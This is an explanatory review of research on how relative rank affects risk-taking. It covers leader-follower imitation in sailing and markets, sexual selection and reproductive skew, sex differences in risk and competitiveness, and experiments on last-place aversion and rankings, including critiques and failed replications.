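Rtischev recounts how Debra Aron and Edward Lazear applied the sailing example to companies in 1990. In their model, a company that is behind abandons the existing product to develop a risky substitute. The market leader then switches to it too, so the whole industry takes on the risk.

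Ross and Sharapov (2015), in *When the Leader Follows*, studied the strategy using data from head-to-head races in the 2011–12 America's Cup World Series, where instruments recorded the yachts' movements many times a second. They concluded that copying can help a leader stay ahead and, according to Working Capital Review, believe it is more effective in volatile conditions. The table gives a reason, since perfect copying removes a 24% chance of losing when the standard deviations are 1, but a 41% chance when they are 3.

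A leader also has to be able to copy the follower's move. Imperial College London notes that imitation fails if the leading boat is significantly slower, and may be the wrong strategy if absolute performance matters more than relative performance. A leader with several rivals cannot follow them all if they choose different courses. Singleton, in *Researchers reveal how the America's Cup teaches businesses about rivalry*, describes a later study by the same researchers that used fleet races to examine when imitation helps against several competitors.

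### Testing whether people want to keep up or get ahead

In *Peer effects and risk sharing in experimental asset markets*, Gortner and van der Weele (2019) tested both attitudes on 278 participants in 28 laboratory markets. An ice-cream share paid off in hot weather and a glove share in cold weather. Traders started each round with ten shares of one kind and could remove their risk by trading until they held equal numbers of each. They belonged to groups of five, and in some markets could see what the rest of their group held.

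In their theory, a fear of falling behind could keep a whole group exposed to needless risk. Suppose a balanced portfolio pays 1 coin for certain, but everyone else in the group holds one that pays 1.2 or 0.8. Utility is logarithmic, and a trader loses another 0.5 units of utility for each coin they fall behind the group. A trader who moves 0.01 coins from the better outcome to the worse one gains about 0.0021 units from the lower risk. But the trader then falls behind whenever the group does well, and loses 0.0025 units on average. So nobody moves toward the balanced portfolio, although everyone would be better off if they all did.

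Group members held more similar portfolios when they could see one another's holdings. Gortner and van der Weele used a measure that is 0 if everyone in a group holds the same unbalanced portfolio and 1 if the group's unbalanced holdings cancel out. In the last five rounds, the measure averaged 0.81 with information about the group and 0.90 without. This is evidence of copying, but the effect is modest.

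By the final round, traders who could see their group's holdings were taking 27% less risk than those who could not. Those whose earnings would have differed most from their group's tended to reduce their risk in the next round. Gortner and van der Weele had not predicted the lower risk, and the difference was not statistically significant when they compared only market averages.

In other markets, the top earner in each group received a star with no cash value. By the final round, traders in these markets held about one more unmatched share than traders who saw only their group's holdings. This suggests that drawing attention to winners can make people want to get ahead of others rather than just keep up, but the difference was significant only when the analysis included the last round. Marking the lowest earner instead had no significant effect.

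Traders may also copy other people because they think those people know something. In 2014 Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues separated this motive from the others in a field experiment with clients of a Brazilian brokerage. They offered an investment to pairs of friends or relatives, and used a lottery to decide whether the first investor in each pair could buy it. Of the second investors, 42% wanted to buy when they heard nothing about the first investor's choice, 71% when they heard that the first investor had wanted the asset but lost the lottery, and 93% when they heard that the first investor now owned it. The increase from 42% to 71% reflects learning, while the further increase to 93% may reflect a wish to keep up, or the fact that friends who own the same investment can talk about it.

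Lahno and Serra-Garcia (2015), in *Peer effects in risk taking*, compared participants whose peers had chosen a lottery with participants whose peers had been given one. Imitation was the most common response in both cases, but the peer's influence nearly doubled when the peer had chosen. The possible gaps in winnings were the same either way, so concern for relative payoffs can explain only about half of the larger effect.

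The evidence on bubbles is harder to interpret. In *Relative Performance Information in Asset Markets*, Haruvy found that laboratory bubbles were larger when traders saw the highest payoff in their market than when they saw the lowest. Fear of missing out could explain this, but traders who compare themselves with the top earner may also feel they are losing and gamble to catch up.

Data on actual portfolios give the theory less support. *Portfolio Diversification and City Agglomeration* reports that Swedish investors in cities were less diversified than those in rural areas, as one might expect if city dwellers compete more for scarce goods. But there was little evidence that local social competition was the cause, and somewhat more that city investors diversify less because they believe they have better information.

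## Competition for mates and sex differences in risk-taking

In the models so far, equal success brings every competitor the same number of offspring. In many species, however, a male with several mates can father several times as many young as a male with one, while a female can have only as many as she can carry and feed. Biologists and economists have argued that, because of this difference, selection made males keener on risk and competition than females.

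Reproductive skew is how unequally offspring are divided among the members of one sex or group, and it is usually greater among males. If the males with the most offspring got them by winning more mates, then extra wealth, strength or rank increases a male's number of offspring more than a female's. If those gains also come in jumps, the curve relating success to offspring is convex in places, and there a gamble can raise a male's expected number of offspring. Tendencies to gamble and compete would then spread, and they would appear mainly in males if hormones or other signals activate them in only one sex.

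High reproductive skew alone doesn't make gambling worthwhile. Suppose four males own 1, 2, 3 and 14 units of food, and each unit yields one offspring. The richest male fathers 70% of the young, but every male is risk-neutral about food because each unit is worth the same to him. Skew can also come from luck that no inherited trait can improve.

### Bateman's flies and Trivers's theory

In 1948 the geneticist Angus Bateman put three or five fruit flies of each sex in small bottles and let them mate for three or four days. Each fly carried its own visible mutation, which identified some of its offspring. Bateman reported that the number of mates and the number of offspring both varied more among males than among females. Males also had more offspring when they had more mates, but extra mates made little difference to how many offspring females had. The slope of the relationship between number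 of mates and number of offspring is now called the Bateman gradient.

Robert Trivers gave a general explanation in 1972 based on parental investment, which he defined as anything a parent does for one offspring that improves its chance of survival but leaves the parent less able to invest in others. The sex that invests less can return to mating sooner, so at any moment its available members outnumber their potential partners and compete for them. If males invest more, the theory predicts that females will compete for them, as happens in some pipefish, whose males carry the eggs.

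Trivers's paper made Bateman's experiment famous, but nobody repeated it with the original method until Gowaty, Kim and Anderson did so in *No evidence of sexual selection in a repetition of Bateman's classic study* (2012) and found a serious flaw. Each parent carries a mutation and passes it to half its young, so a quarter of all offspring should carry mutations from both parents. Only these offspring show which flies mated with each other. Of the 8,093 offspring in the new experiment, just 15% carried both mutations, apparently because many such flies died before anyone could count them. The same shortage occurred when the researchers kept flies in single pairs, without competition for mates.

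The missing offspring made some flies appear never to have mated. The method counted 43 males and 21 females as having no mates, but 15 of those males had fathered a total of 245 offspring, and four of the females had produced a total of 17. Reclassifying these flies leaves 28 males and 17 females without known mates, which halves the difference between the sexes. *Bateman's Data*, a reanalysis of Bateman's handwritten laboratory notes, also concluded that his results were inconsistent with Bateman's principles.

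In 2016 Tim Janicke and colleagues combined data from 66 animal species and found that, on average, males varied more than females in reproductive success and gained more from each additional mate. This general pattern has better support than the experiment that made it famous. There were many exceptions, so the size of the difference has to be measured separately for each species, including humans.

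### Why a poor male may have little to lose

In 1979 Paul Rubin and Chris Paul proposed that young men gamble to become rich enough to marry. Suppose no woman will marry a man with fewer than 100 coins. A man with 40 coins will have no children if he plays safe. If he stakes them all on a bet with a 30% chance of paying 100 coins, he loses 10 coins on average but raises his chance of marrying from zero to 30%. A man with 120 coins should refuse even a fair toss for 30, because losing would leave him with too few coins to marry. The model therefore predicts that men will gamble when they are young and poor, and become cautious once they can afford to marry.

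Rubin and Paul take the threshold as given. In Robson's more formal 1996 model, women can share a husband, and each chooses a man by the share of his wealth she would receive. The threshold therefore depends on what other men own.

Suppose a woman can always find an unmarried man with 16 units of wealth, and each wife's number of children is the square root of her share of her husband's wealth. She will marry a man who already has a wife only if her share would be at least 16 units.

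| Man's wealth | Wives | Children if he doesn't bet | Average after a fair toss for 8 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 16 | 1 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 24 | 1 | 4.9 | 6 |

The man with 8 units bets because he has no children to lose, and the man with 24 bets because a win would bring him a second wife. The man with 16 units refuses the toss, as does a woman with a share of 16, because it would lower her average from 4 children to 3.9. If all the men became twice as rich, the going share would rise to 32 units, so a man with 16 could not marry.

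The poor man should also stake everything he has. If he keeps 4 of his 8 units, a fair bet gives him a one-in-three chance of reaching 16, compared with one in two if he stakes all 8. A lottery ticket with one chance in 20 of winning 160 units would suit him as well as the coin toss, because 160 units would support ten wives. In Dekel and Scotchmer's summary of the 1996 model, males who gamble at all choose very risky gambles. In their own model, the conjecture about male risk-taking does not always hold, because a safe choice can win when the competing groups are small.

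Robson later remarked that such simple models seem to exaggerate the difference between the sexes. One reason is that they leave out much of what fathers do. In the example, a man with 32 units has 8 children with two wives and 5.7 with one, so the second wife adds 41%. If children depended more heavily on resources that wives must share, so that each wife's number of children was proportional to her share raised to the power 0.9 instead of 0.5, a second wife would add only 7%. A man would then have much less reason to gamble for a second wife.

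### When women are scarce

A shortage of women may encourage men to gamble even under monogamy. Hopkins extended his model of ranked rewards to a marriage market with more men than women. In the model, men choose how much of their wealth to invest in something a wife would value, such as a house, and women prefer men who are richer and invest more.

If there are 120 men for every 100 women, the poorest sixth of the men stay single. The rest still marry in order of wealth, but a man who overtakes 1% of the men now moves past 1.2% of the women. Gains in wealth therefore improve his match faster than if the numbers were equal. Hopkins proves that, under some conditions on utility and the distribution of wealth, adding men raises the wealth needed to marry and makes men near that cutoff more willing to gamble. Poorer men may gamble too, but only on bets large enough to take them over the cutoff.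 Everyone in the model is cautious after matching, so risk-taking is concentrated among the young.

Hopkins cites several studies that fit this prediction. Parts of India and China with more men per woman had more crime, and those in China also had more entrepreneurship. Other studies found more violent crime in societies that allow polygamy, which also leaves some men without wives. However, these places differ in many other ways, and Ryan Schacht and colleagues reported in 2016 that violent crime in the United States was higher in counties where men were scarce. One possible reason is that men who can easily find a partner compete for several instead of settling down with one.

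Experiments on animals avoid comparing places that differ in many ways. *A male-biased sex ratio increases the opportunity for precopulatory sexual selection* (2025) varied the proportion of males in groups of fruit flies. Sexual selection was stronger in males than in females, and males' reproductive success varied more in groups with a higher proportion of males. But a higher proportion of males didn't increase the number of offspring a male gained from each extra mate, and chance could explain the greater variation.

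Chance alone could leave many males without a mate. Suppose ten females each mate once, with a male picked at random. Each male then has a 35% chance of not mating if there are ten males, and a 60% chance if there are 20, even though no male is better at competing than another. Counting unmated males is therefore a poor way to measure how much a male would gain by taking risks.

### How unequally people reproduce

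Elephant seals are the standard example of extreme male competition. Few males ever breed, but the most successful can father around 100 pups, while even a very prolific female has only about ten.

Reproduction is much less unequal among humans. In *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals*, Ross, Hooper and colleagues (2023) compared 80,223 people from 90 societies with 49 other mammal species. Their index of skew is zero when offspring are divided as unequally as chance alone would produce, and positive when the division is more unequal. Men had lower skew on average than males of other mammals, and the difference between the sexes was also smaller in humans, although both measures were within the mammalian range.

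The contrast remained when the comparison included only polygynous human societies and polygynous species. On a square-root version of the index, the gap between male and female skew was 0.80 smaller in the human societies. Among humans, the gap was only 0.13 larger where polygyny was the norm than where monogamy was. Even in societies that allow polygyny, most men don't have several wives. Among foragers, about 14% of married men do.

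Ross and colleagues suggest two main reasons. Human children depend heavily on both parents, so a man who divides his resources among several families gains less from each. Many societies also have rules or customs that limit polygyny. Neither reason explains all the results. For example, men's skew was not clearly lower in monogamous societies than in polygynous ones, and much of the change in the sex difference came from women's skew. Most of the human data also came from people's own reports of their children, which could miss some inequality if men had children outside their recorded relationships.

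A smaller comparison, *Bateman's principles and human sex roles* (2009), found that men's reproductive success varied significantly more than women's among the highly polygynous Dogon of Mali, but found no significant difference among the monogamous Pitcairn Islanders or the mildly polygynous Aka of central Africa. A theory that assumes men compete as intensely as male elephant seals would therefore not fit any human society closely, and would fit some badly.

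Reproductive inequality among females can also be important. *The legacy of privilege* (2026) found that in spotted hyenas, numbers of offspring were more unequal among males than among females in a given year, but about equally unequal over a lifetime. Numbers of grandoffspring and great-grandoffspring were more unequal among females, because social advantages pass down the generations. In such a species, a female may gain more from high rank than her own number of offspring suggests.

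### Whether status brings men more children

The argument also requires that successful men have more children. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) combined 288 results from 46 studies. It measured status by physical strength and size, hunting skill, wealth or political influence, and reproductive success by measures such as number of wives, births and surviving children. The average correlation between the two was 0.19. In other primates, the correlation between male rank and mating success was 0.80. Both figures are on a transformed scale, on which 0.80 is equivalent to an ordinary correlation of about 0.66.

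The link between men's status and surviving children was stronger in polygynous societies, at 0.30, than in monogamous ones, at 0.19. Status was more closely related to how many children men had than to whether those children survived, which suggests that it helped more in finding mates than in raising children. The relationship was about as strong among foragers as among farmers, so it did not depend on the large fortunes that farming made possible. This makes it plausible that selection favored a desire for status long before agriculture, though perhaps only weakly.

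Men may gain status through steady work as well as through danger, so a correlation between status and number of children does not show that taking risks for status increases reproductive success. Evidence about warriors is more relevant but mixed. Von Rueden and Jaeggi note that warriors had more surviving children among the Yanomamö but not among the Waorani, another Amazonian people with a similar way of life.

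### Homicide and the choice to compete

Killing a rival is a very dangerous way to compete. In 1985, Margo Wilson and Martin Daly presented an analysis of homicides committed in Detroit in 1972 as evidence of what they called the "young male syndrome." Most killers and victims were men, and a disproportionate number in both groups were young, unmarried and unemployed. About 40% of the men in each group had no job, compared with 11% of all adult men in the city. Many of the killings grew out of disputes over status, some of which had begun with a trivial insult.

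This matches Rubin and Paul's picture of young men with little to lose. But these men may have been poor and single because they were violent, or violent because they lived in dangerous neighborhoods. In later work, Daly and Wilson found that men in Chicago killed unrelated men about 30 times as often as men in England and Wales did, although in both places the rate peaked in early adulthood and then fell. The evolutionary account predicts this shared age pattern, but the large difference in rates shows that local conditions also matter a great deal.

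Laboratory experiments can measure competitiveness without putting participants in danger. In 2007 Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund asked 40 men and 40 women to add up as many sets of five two-digit numbers as they could in five minutes. The participants first worked for 50 cents per correct answer, and then in a tournament that paid the best of four participants $2 per correct answer and the others nothing. Men and women performed about equally well. When they could choose how to be paid for the next round, 73% of the men and 35% of the women chose the tournament.

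Part of this gap came from confidence, since 75% of the men believed they had come first in their group of four, compared with 43% of the women. After Niederle and Vesterlund controlled for performance, confidence and attitudes to risk and feedback, a gap of about 16 percentage points remained, which they attributed to a difference in the taste for competition. Benjamin Gillen, Erik Snowberg and Leeat Yariv challenged this conclusion in 2019. They measured risk attitudes and confidence several times among students at the California Institute of Technology to reduce measurement error, and found that these two factors explained the whole gap. If so, men enter more tournaments because they are more willing to take risks and more confident of winning, and a separate taste for competition isn't needed to explain the difference.

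### How large the differences are

In Armin Falk and colleagues' survey of 76 countries, men were about a sixth of a standard deviation more willing to take risks than women. If answers follow bell curves, a randomly chosen man is more willing to take risks than a randomly chosen woman about 55% of the time. An earlier review of 150 studies, published in 1999 by James Byrnes, David Miller and William Schafer, found a similar average difference of 0.13 standard deviations.

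A small average difference has larger effects at the extremes. With the same two bell curves, men would make up about 60% of the most risk-tolerant 1% of people. But men are about 90% of homicide suspects worldwide, so the modest gap in general attitudes to risk cannot by itself explain the large gap in violence, which must also depend on strength, aggression, upbringing or other differences.

The economist Julie Nelson argues that researchers have exaggerated small sex differences in risk-taking. In 2015 she reanalyzed 35 works on gender and risk and found that the results were mixed and that men's and women's choices overlapped heavily. She has also reported signs of publication bias. If journals prefer results that match the stereotype, the average difference across published studies will be too large.

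In 2016, Antonio Filippin and Paolo Crosetto tested whether publication bias could explain the sex difference in risk-taking. They gathered the original data from 54 experiments that used the same lottery task, including many whose results had never been reported by sex. Fewer than one in ten experiments showed a significant difference, but the roughly 7,000 participants taken together showed the same gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation. An experiment would need more than 1,100 participants to detect a gap this small reliably, and these had about 130 on average. Publication bias may therefore have exaggerated the difference, but it did not create it. The gap also depended on the task and tended to be larger when one option was completely safe.

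### Social explanations

Uri Gneezy, Kenneth Leonard and John List tested in 2009 whether the gap in competitiveness depends on how a society treats women. They compared the Maasai of Tanzania, who are strongly patriarchal, with the Khasi of northeast India, who pass property from mother to daughter. Participants threw a tennis ball into a bucket ten times. They chose either a fixed sum for each success, or three times as much if they beat an unknown opponent and nothing if they lost.

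| Society | Men who chose to compete | Women who chose to compete |
|---|---|---|
| Maasai | 50% | 26% |
| Khasi | 39% | 54% |

Only about 80 Khasi took part, so chance could explain why their women competed more than their men. The contrast between the two societies is harder to attribute to chance and is strong evidence against a fixed sex difference in willingness to compete. A follow-up study with children in northeast India, published in 2013, found no sex difference in competitiveness at any age in a matrilineal society, while girls in a nearby patriarchal society became less competitive around puberty.

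The sex difference in attitudes to risk may be more persistent. In 2012 Binglin Gong and Chun-Lei Yang compared two peoples in southwestern China, the matrilineal Mosuo and the patriarchal Yi. Women were more cautious than men in both groups, but the gap was smaller among the Mosuo.

In the survey of 76 countries, Falk and Johannes Hermle found that sex differences in economic preferences, including willingness to take risks, were larger in countries that were richer and had more equality between men and women. If unequal treatment caused the whole difference, it should be smallest in the most equal countries. Falk and Hermle suggest that people with more resources and freedom can act more fully on preferences that differ between the sexes. But those preferences could still come from upbringing, and women in different countries may compare themselves with different people when they judge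 how willing they are to take risks.

An evolved tendency can produce different behavior in different circumstances. In Hopkins's model, a man's attitude to risk depends on his wealth, whether he has married and how many rivals he has. Selection could have shaped both sexes to respond to the rewards for competing, and women in a society like the Khasi's may have more to compete for. This version of the theory fits the field experiments better than one in which men are always bolder. It is also harder to test, because differences in upbringing could produce many of the same results.

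## Experiments and field studies on rank and risk

Someone who gambles to win a promotion or a mate may care only about the prize. To find out whether rank itself changes risk-taking, researchers have to remove the prize, or make it very small, and see whether people of different ranks still take different amounts of risk. In several such studies, people who were behind took more risk, but the studies differ on which rank matters most.

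### Gambling to leave last place

Last-place aversion is a dislike of being last, beyond a general wish for higher rank. Kuziemko, Buell and colleagues (2013) tested it in *Last-Place Aversion* with 84 participants in groups of six. At the start of each round, a computer randomly gave each player in a group a different amount, from $1.75 to $3.00 in 25-cent steps, and showed everyone the ranking. Each player then chose between 13 cents for certain and a gamble worth about the same on average, with a 75% chance of winning 50 cents and a 25% chance of losing a dollar.

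The players gained nothing from their rank. They sat in screened booths under names they chose, and the computer reshuffled the ranks after every round. The researchers paid only one player per session, for one round. In experiments where people can't compare themselves with others, those with less money usually gamble less, so the player with $1.75 should have been the most cautious.

Last-place aversion and a general liking for rank predict different patterns. If the other five players all take the sure payment, choosing the gamble has these effects:

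| Starting place | Average change in rank | Change in the chance of finishing last |
|---|---|---|
| First | Down 1 | None |
| Second | Down 0.25 | Up 25 points |
| Third | None | Up 25 points |
| Fourth | Up 0.25 | Up 25 points |
| Fifth | Up 0.5 | Up 25 points |
| Last | Up 0.75 | Down 75 points |

If players like higher rank in general, they should gamble a little more with each step down the table, but if they only dislike being last, they should gamble much more in last place than anywhere else.

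The results looked more like the second pattern. Players in last place gambled about 70% of the time and the rest about 57%, with little difference between first place and fifth. But the evidence for a special effect of last place is not strong. When Kuziemko and colleagues allowed for a steady effect of rank, the extra gambling in last place fell from 13 percentage points to 10, and the remaining difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.108). Players in second to fifth place also gambled about as often as the leader, even though they had more reason to be cautious because a loss could put them last.

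Another possible explanation is that the last-place player had no rank to lose. Adjusting for the average change in rank reduced the effect to 11 points. The effect also remained after adjusting for whether players were below the median or had dropped in rank since the previous round, either of which might have made them feel they were losing.

A second version of the game, with 12 groups, let winnings and losses carry over from round to round. This time the bottom two players gambled more than the rest. The extra gambling disappeared in rounds when the last-place player was too far behind to catch the fifth-place player even by winning, assuming the fifth-place player took the sure payment. Someone who only wanted to recover lost money would still have had a reason to gamble in those rounds, so this is better evidence that rank was the motive. Weightlifters likewise took fewer risks when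 a medal was out of reach.

### Helping the person below

A second kind of experiment involved no risk. Forty-two people played in groups of six, with amounts from $1 to $6. Each had to give an extra $2, supplied by the researchers, to the person ranked just above or just below them. A player with $2 who gave the extra money to the person with $1 would raise that person to $3 and fall into last place without losing any money.

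Players gave the money to the poorer person 75% of the time overall, but those in second-to-last place did so less than 60% of the time. A dislike of inequality doesn't easily explain this, because giving to the person below has the same effect on the usual measure of inequality from any of these places. To test whether players wanted to be in the top half, Kuziemko and colleagues ran the game again with 72 people in groups of eight. Players just below the middle were as generous as those higher up, and those near the bottom were again less willing to give to the poorer person.

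The researchers then looked for the same pattern in views on redistribution by surveying 489 American workers when the federal minimum wage was $7.25 an hour. Nearly 80% wanted it raised, but support was lowest among those earning between $7.26 and $8.25, who might have ended up earning the new minimum. After adjusting for background and politics, the researchers found that these workers were about 14 percentage points less likely than others to support an increase.

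The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for workers' reported fear of losing their jobs. But when they adjusted only for hourly wages, the gap across the full sample was 9 points and not statistically significant. In the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, people above the poverty line but below the median income also supported redistribution less than their backgrounds would predict. They might have feared being overtaken by poorer people, but they might also have hoped to become rich or thought the benefits would go to someone else. The surveys included no questions about gambling, so at most they suggest that the dislike of last place extends beyond the laboratory.

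### Retests of last-place aversion

Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, repeated 18 published experiments, including the six-player giving game. The game's original result was fairly weak. Players in second-to-last place had given to the person below them about 12 percentage points less often than players in second to fourth place, with a *p*-value of about 0.07. The retest needed about three times as many players to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect that size. Eleven of the 18 experiments replicated, but the giving game did not. FORRT, an open-research network, lists the attempt as failed in the *Last-Place Aversion* entry of its public atlas of replications.

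Martinangeli and Windsteiger (2020), in *Last word not yet spoken*, also failed to find last-place aversion when they repeated the giving game. When they changed the design so that players kept the same rank from round to round, players especially disliked being last, and those at most ranks disliked being overtaken, possibly because people care more about a rank once they have held it for a while. These effects need to be retested because they appeared only after the design changed.

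Neither project repeated the lottery game, so the evidence that people gamble to leave last place still comes largely from the original 14 groups and the 12 whose balances carried over. *Last Place Aversion in Queues* (Buell, 2019) documents the same dislike of being last among people waiting in line, but leaving a queue is a different choice from taking a fair gamble.

### First place in contests without prizes

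People may care more about first place when they think of a ranking as a contest. In *Preferences for rank in competition*, Shechter and Hardisty (2020) asked more than 3,000 people to imagine an anonymous contest with no prizes, to walk the most steps in a month or solve the most puzzles. The contest had six entrants in the two larger studies, which had 1,960 and 1,001 online participants.

Participants chose between a strategy that guaranteed a particular place, such as third, and one that led to either first place or last. The researchers varied the odds until the participant found the two about equally good. If someone is indifferent between a sure third place and a 40% chance of first, third place has a utility of 0.4 on a scale where last is 0 and first is 1.

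On average, second place had a utility of about 0.57 and second-to-last about 0.22. If every step up the ranking were worth the same, these figures would be 0.8 and 0.2. The typical participant would therefore give up a guaranteed second place for a 60% chance of coming first and a 40% chance of coming last.

About 80% of participants valued the step from second to first more than the step from third to second, which makes them risk-seeking in second place. About 70% were risk-averse in second-to-last place, because they valued staying out of last place more than moving up one place. First place mattered more than last place to more than two thirds of participants.

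This differs from the lottery game, where players in first and second place gambled no more than those in the middle. Shechter and Hardisty suggest that people care little about coming first when a computer assigns ranks at random, and much more when they have to earn them. Participants may also have drawn on their experience of real contests, where first place takes more skill and often some boldness, even though the instructions described the two strategies as equally hard work. The choices were hypothetical too, so participants lost nothing real by giving up second place.

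In an experiment reported in 2019, David Gill and colleagues found that people increased their effort most after learning that they had ranked first or last. This gives some support to the idea that both the top and bottom of a ranking matter, though the experiment studied effort rather than risk.

### Rankings that pay nothing

In a 2014 experiment, Oege Dijk, Martin Holmén and Michael Kirchler tested whether investors respond to a ranking that does not affect their pay. They looked at skewness, which describes whether an asset's unusual results are mostly large gains or large losses. Suppose one asset gains 3 coins one time in ten and otherwise loses a third of a coin, while another gains a third of a coin nine times in ten and otherwise loses 3. Both have an average return of zero and the same variance. An investor who is 2 coins behind a rival whose total stays the same can catch up only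 with the first asset. An investor who is slightly ahead will probably stay ahead with the second asset but fall behind with the first.

Participants who were behind favored assets with a small chance of a large gain, while those who were ahead favored assets with a small chance of a large loss. The pattern appeared both when participants competed for money and when they only saw the ranking. A study that measured only portfolio variance could have missed this pattern.

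Finance professionals may be especially sensitive to rankings. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, compared the investment decisions of 657 professionals and 432 students. Both groups took more risk when rank determined pay. When rank did not affect pay, a ranking still made professionals who were behind take more risk, but had no such effect on students. The result for professionals held whether the researchers described the task as an investment or in abstract terms.

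An early draft, also called *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, reported results for the first 204 professionals. The rankings were anonymous, so the professionals could not impress others with a high rank, and paying them according to rank did not further increase their risk-taking. The draft concluded that they wanted to think well of themselves. They may also have been acting out of habit, because a manager with a low ranking at work can lose clients or a job, although a low rank had no such consequences in the experiment.

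Professionals and students responded differently to unpaid rankings, but the comparison does not show why. The difference could come from training or from the kind of people who choose the industry. The two groups also differ in age, wealth and investment experience, and the researchers could not randomly assign people to careers in finance.

Most professionals invest other people's money. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Delegated Decision Making and Social Competition in the Finance Industry*, studied 965 professionals investing for someone else and found that they too took more risk when they lagged behind. The client bears that risk but gains nothing from the manager's place in the ranking. Field evidence on whether fund managers behave this way is mixed, partly because managers may lose their jobs if they do badly.

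### Feeling poorer than other people

Outside the laboratory, few people know their exact rank, so their risk-taking may depend on where they think they stand. In 2008, Emily Haisley, Romel Mostafa and George Loewenstein changed that belief with a single survey question about income. They paid travelers at a Pittsburgh bus station $5 to fill in the survey. For some, the lowest answer was "less than $100,000," so nearly all of them had to tick the bottom box. For others, the scale started at "less than $10,000" and rose in steps of $10,000, which put most of them in the middle or near the top.

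The researchers then offered them lottery tickets. People who had ticked the bottom box bought about 1.3 tickets on average, compared with about 0.7 for the others. The two groups' actual incomes did not differ systematically, because the researchers assigned the scales at random. Perceived position can therefore affect gambling, as Robson's and Hopkins's models require. But the question may also have put people in a bad mood or reminded them how much money they lacked. Buying one more cheap ticket is also a much smaller risk than staking a livelihood.

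Hill and Buss (2010), in *Risk and relative social rank*, reported larger effects. They asked 95 students to choose between safer and riskier outcomes, and gave another 239 students the same choices but also told them what other people would get. In eight of ten questions about gaining money, the second group chose the riskier option significantly more often. In one question about a pay raise, for example, 66% of the second group took the risk, compared with 21% of the first.

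The design makes this result hard to interpret. In one question, the safe option was a salary of $2,400 a month while coworkers earned $3,000. The alternative was a 66% chance of $2,400, a 33% chance of $2,500 and a small chance of nothing, while coworkers earned $1,000. Students who took the second option accepted about a 1% risk of earning nothing in return for almost certainly earning more than their coworkers instead of less. They may have cared about relative pay without liking risk. The researchers had also reworded the questions, so the comparison with coworkers was not the only difference between the two groups.

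Hill and Buss also mention that students may have taken the risk because they felt a smaller gain than their coworkers' as a loss, and people often take risks to avoid losses. When the questions were about losing money, information about others made no significant difference. Hill and Buss included a question about a vacation prize as a control, since they expected vacations to matter less for competition, but the comparison raised the share who took the risk there too, from 13% to 29%.

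In a 2008 study by Elsa Ermer, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, participants imagined losing money and chose between a sure way to recover part of it and a gamble that might recover more but had the same average outcome. Men chose the gamble more often if they believed that people of equal status were watching and judging their decision. Observers of higher or lower status had no such effect, and neither did equals when the decision was about medical treatment.

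This fits the idea that men compete mainly with those close to them in rank, because a contest with someone far above or below is already decided, better than it fits a simple rule that people gamble more the further they are behind. But the men may have learned that their peers admire boldness. The pattern also appeared in only one of several conditions, so it is more likely to be due to chance than if it had appeared in all of them.

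Real lotteries provide a test with much higher stakes, and chance decides whose neighbor becomes richer. Sumit Agarwal, Vyacheslav Mikhed and Barry Scholnick compared small Canadian neighborhoods where someone had won prizes of different sizes. In their 2016 working paper, each extra thousand Canadian dollars in the prize raised later bankruptcies among the winner's close neighbors by about 2.4%. Neighbors who went bankrupt after larger wins nearby had more expensive houses and cars, but no more in cash or pensions. They seem to have borrowed to keep up with the winner. This increased their risk of financial ruin, but they may have accepted that risk to get the possessions rather than wanting it for its own sake.

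### Inequality and disadvantage

People may also take more risk when the gap between the top and the bottom is wider. Keith Payne, Jazmin Brown-Iannuzzi and Jason Hannay tested this in 2017 in three experiments with 811 participants in total. Participants took greater risks in a gambling game when its outcomes were more unequal, and the effect came from comparing themselves with those who had done better. This agrees with Hopkins's prediction that unequal rewards encourage gambling. However, participants who saw others win a lot might have concluded that large winnings were possible, and so taken more risk even if they did not mind being behind.

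The same researchers found that people in more unequal American states searched online more often for things that suggest financial risk-taking, such as lotteries. The link came mainly from inequality at the top of the income distribution. States also differ in their laws, industries and access to credit, so this correlation is much weaker evidence than the experiments.

Sandeep Mishra and co-authors studied people at a disadvantage. In experiments published in 2014 with Pat Barclay and Martin Lalumière, participants led to feel less competitive than others took more risks. In two experiments in 2015, the researchers paid participants unequally. Those who received less gambled more than participants who had not suffered from inequality, and risk-taking was lower when the researchers reduced the inequality. In such a design, the disadvantaged have less money as well as lower rank, so they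 may gamble to reach the amount they think they deserve, which they could do without knowing their rank.

### Who takes the most risk

The studies that recorded people's exact or approximate place do not agree on where risk-taking is highest:

| Study | What rank brought | Who took more risk |
|---|---|---|
| Kuziemko and colleagues, ranks reshuffled | Nothing | Last place |
| Kuziemko and colleagues, balances carried over | Nothing | The last two places |
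| Shechter and Hardisty | Nothing, in an imagined contest | Second place |
| Kirchler and colleagues, ranking without pay | Nothing | Professionals who were behind |
| Genakos and Pagliero's weightlifters | Medals and titles | Those just behind the leaders |

The studies may disagree partly because people in each setting regard different things as success. In a contest, first place stands out, and the person in second needs only a small gain to reach it. When a computer assigns everyone an amount of money, nobody has won anything, and being the poorest may stand out more. In both cases people gamble when a win could move them across a boundary they care about. Being behind is not enough to make people gamble more, since the last-place players who could not catch up and the weightlifters far from a medal did not.

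People in the middle of the ranking rarely stand out in these studies, but the studies are a poor test of whether they should. In Robson's model, people gamble where the number of others rises steeply just above them. The players in the lottery game were all 25 cents apart, so nobody had a crowd just above. A better test would keep one player's money and choices the same across groups, but space the amounts evenly in some groups and bunch the others' amounts just above that player in the rest. If rank matters as the model assumes, the player should gamble more when just below the crowd.

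### Whether the tendency evolved

Kuziemko and colleagues suggest how selection could have produced last-place aversion. In a monogamous society with about as many men as women, only those at the very bottom would fail to marry. This is close to the rule under which everyone except the poorest has children, which favors caution in people who are safely above the bottom. If instead only the top male had many mates, selection would favor gambling for first place. An evolutionary explanation can therefore accommodate either last-place aversion or gambling for first place, depending on what one assumes about ancestral mating, so observing either one is not a strong test of the explanation.

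Learning could produce the same behavior. Children learn early that coming last is unpleasant and that winners get attention, and adults learn that rank affects pay and friendship. A habit learned this way might persist in an experiment where rank brings no reward, just as an inherited tendency would. The contrast between students and finance professionals shows that experience or self-selection can matter, but it is also compatible with an inherited tendency that a competitive workplace strengthens.

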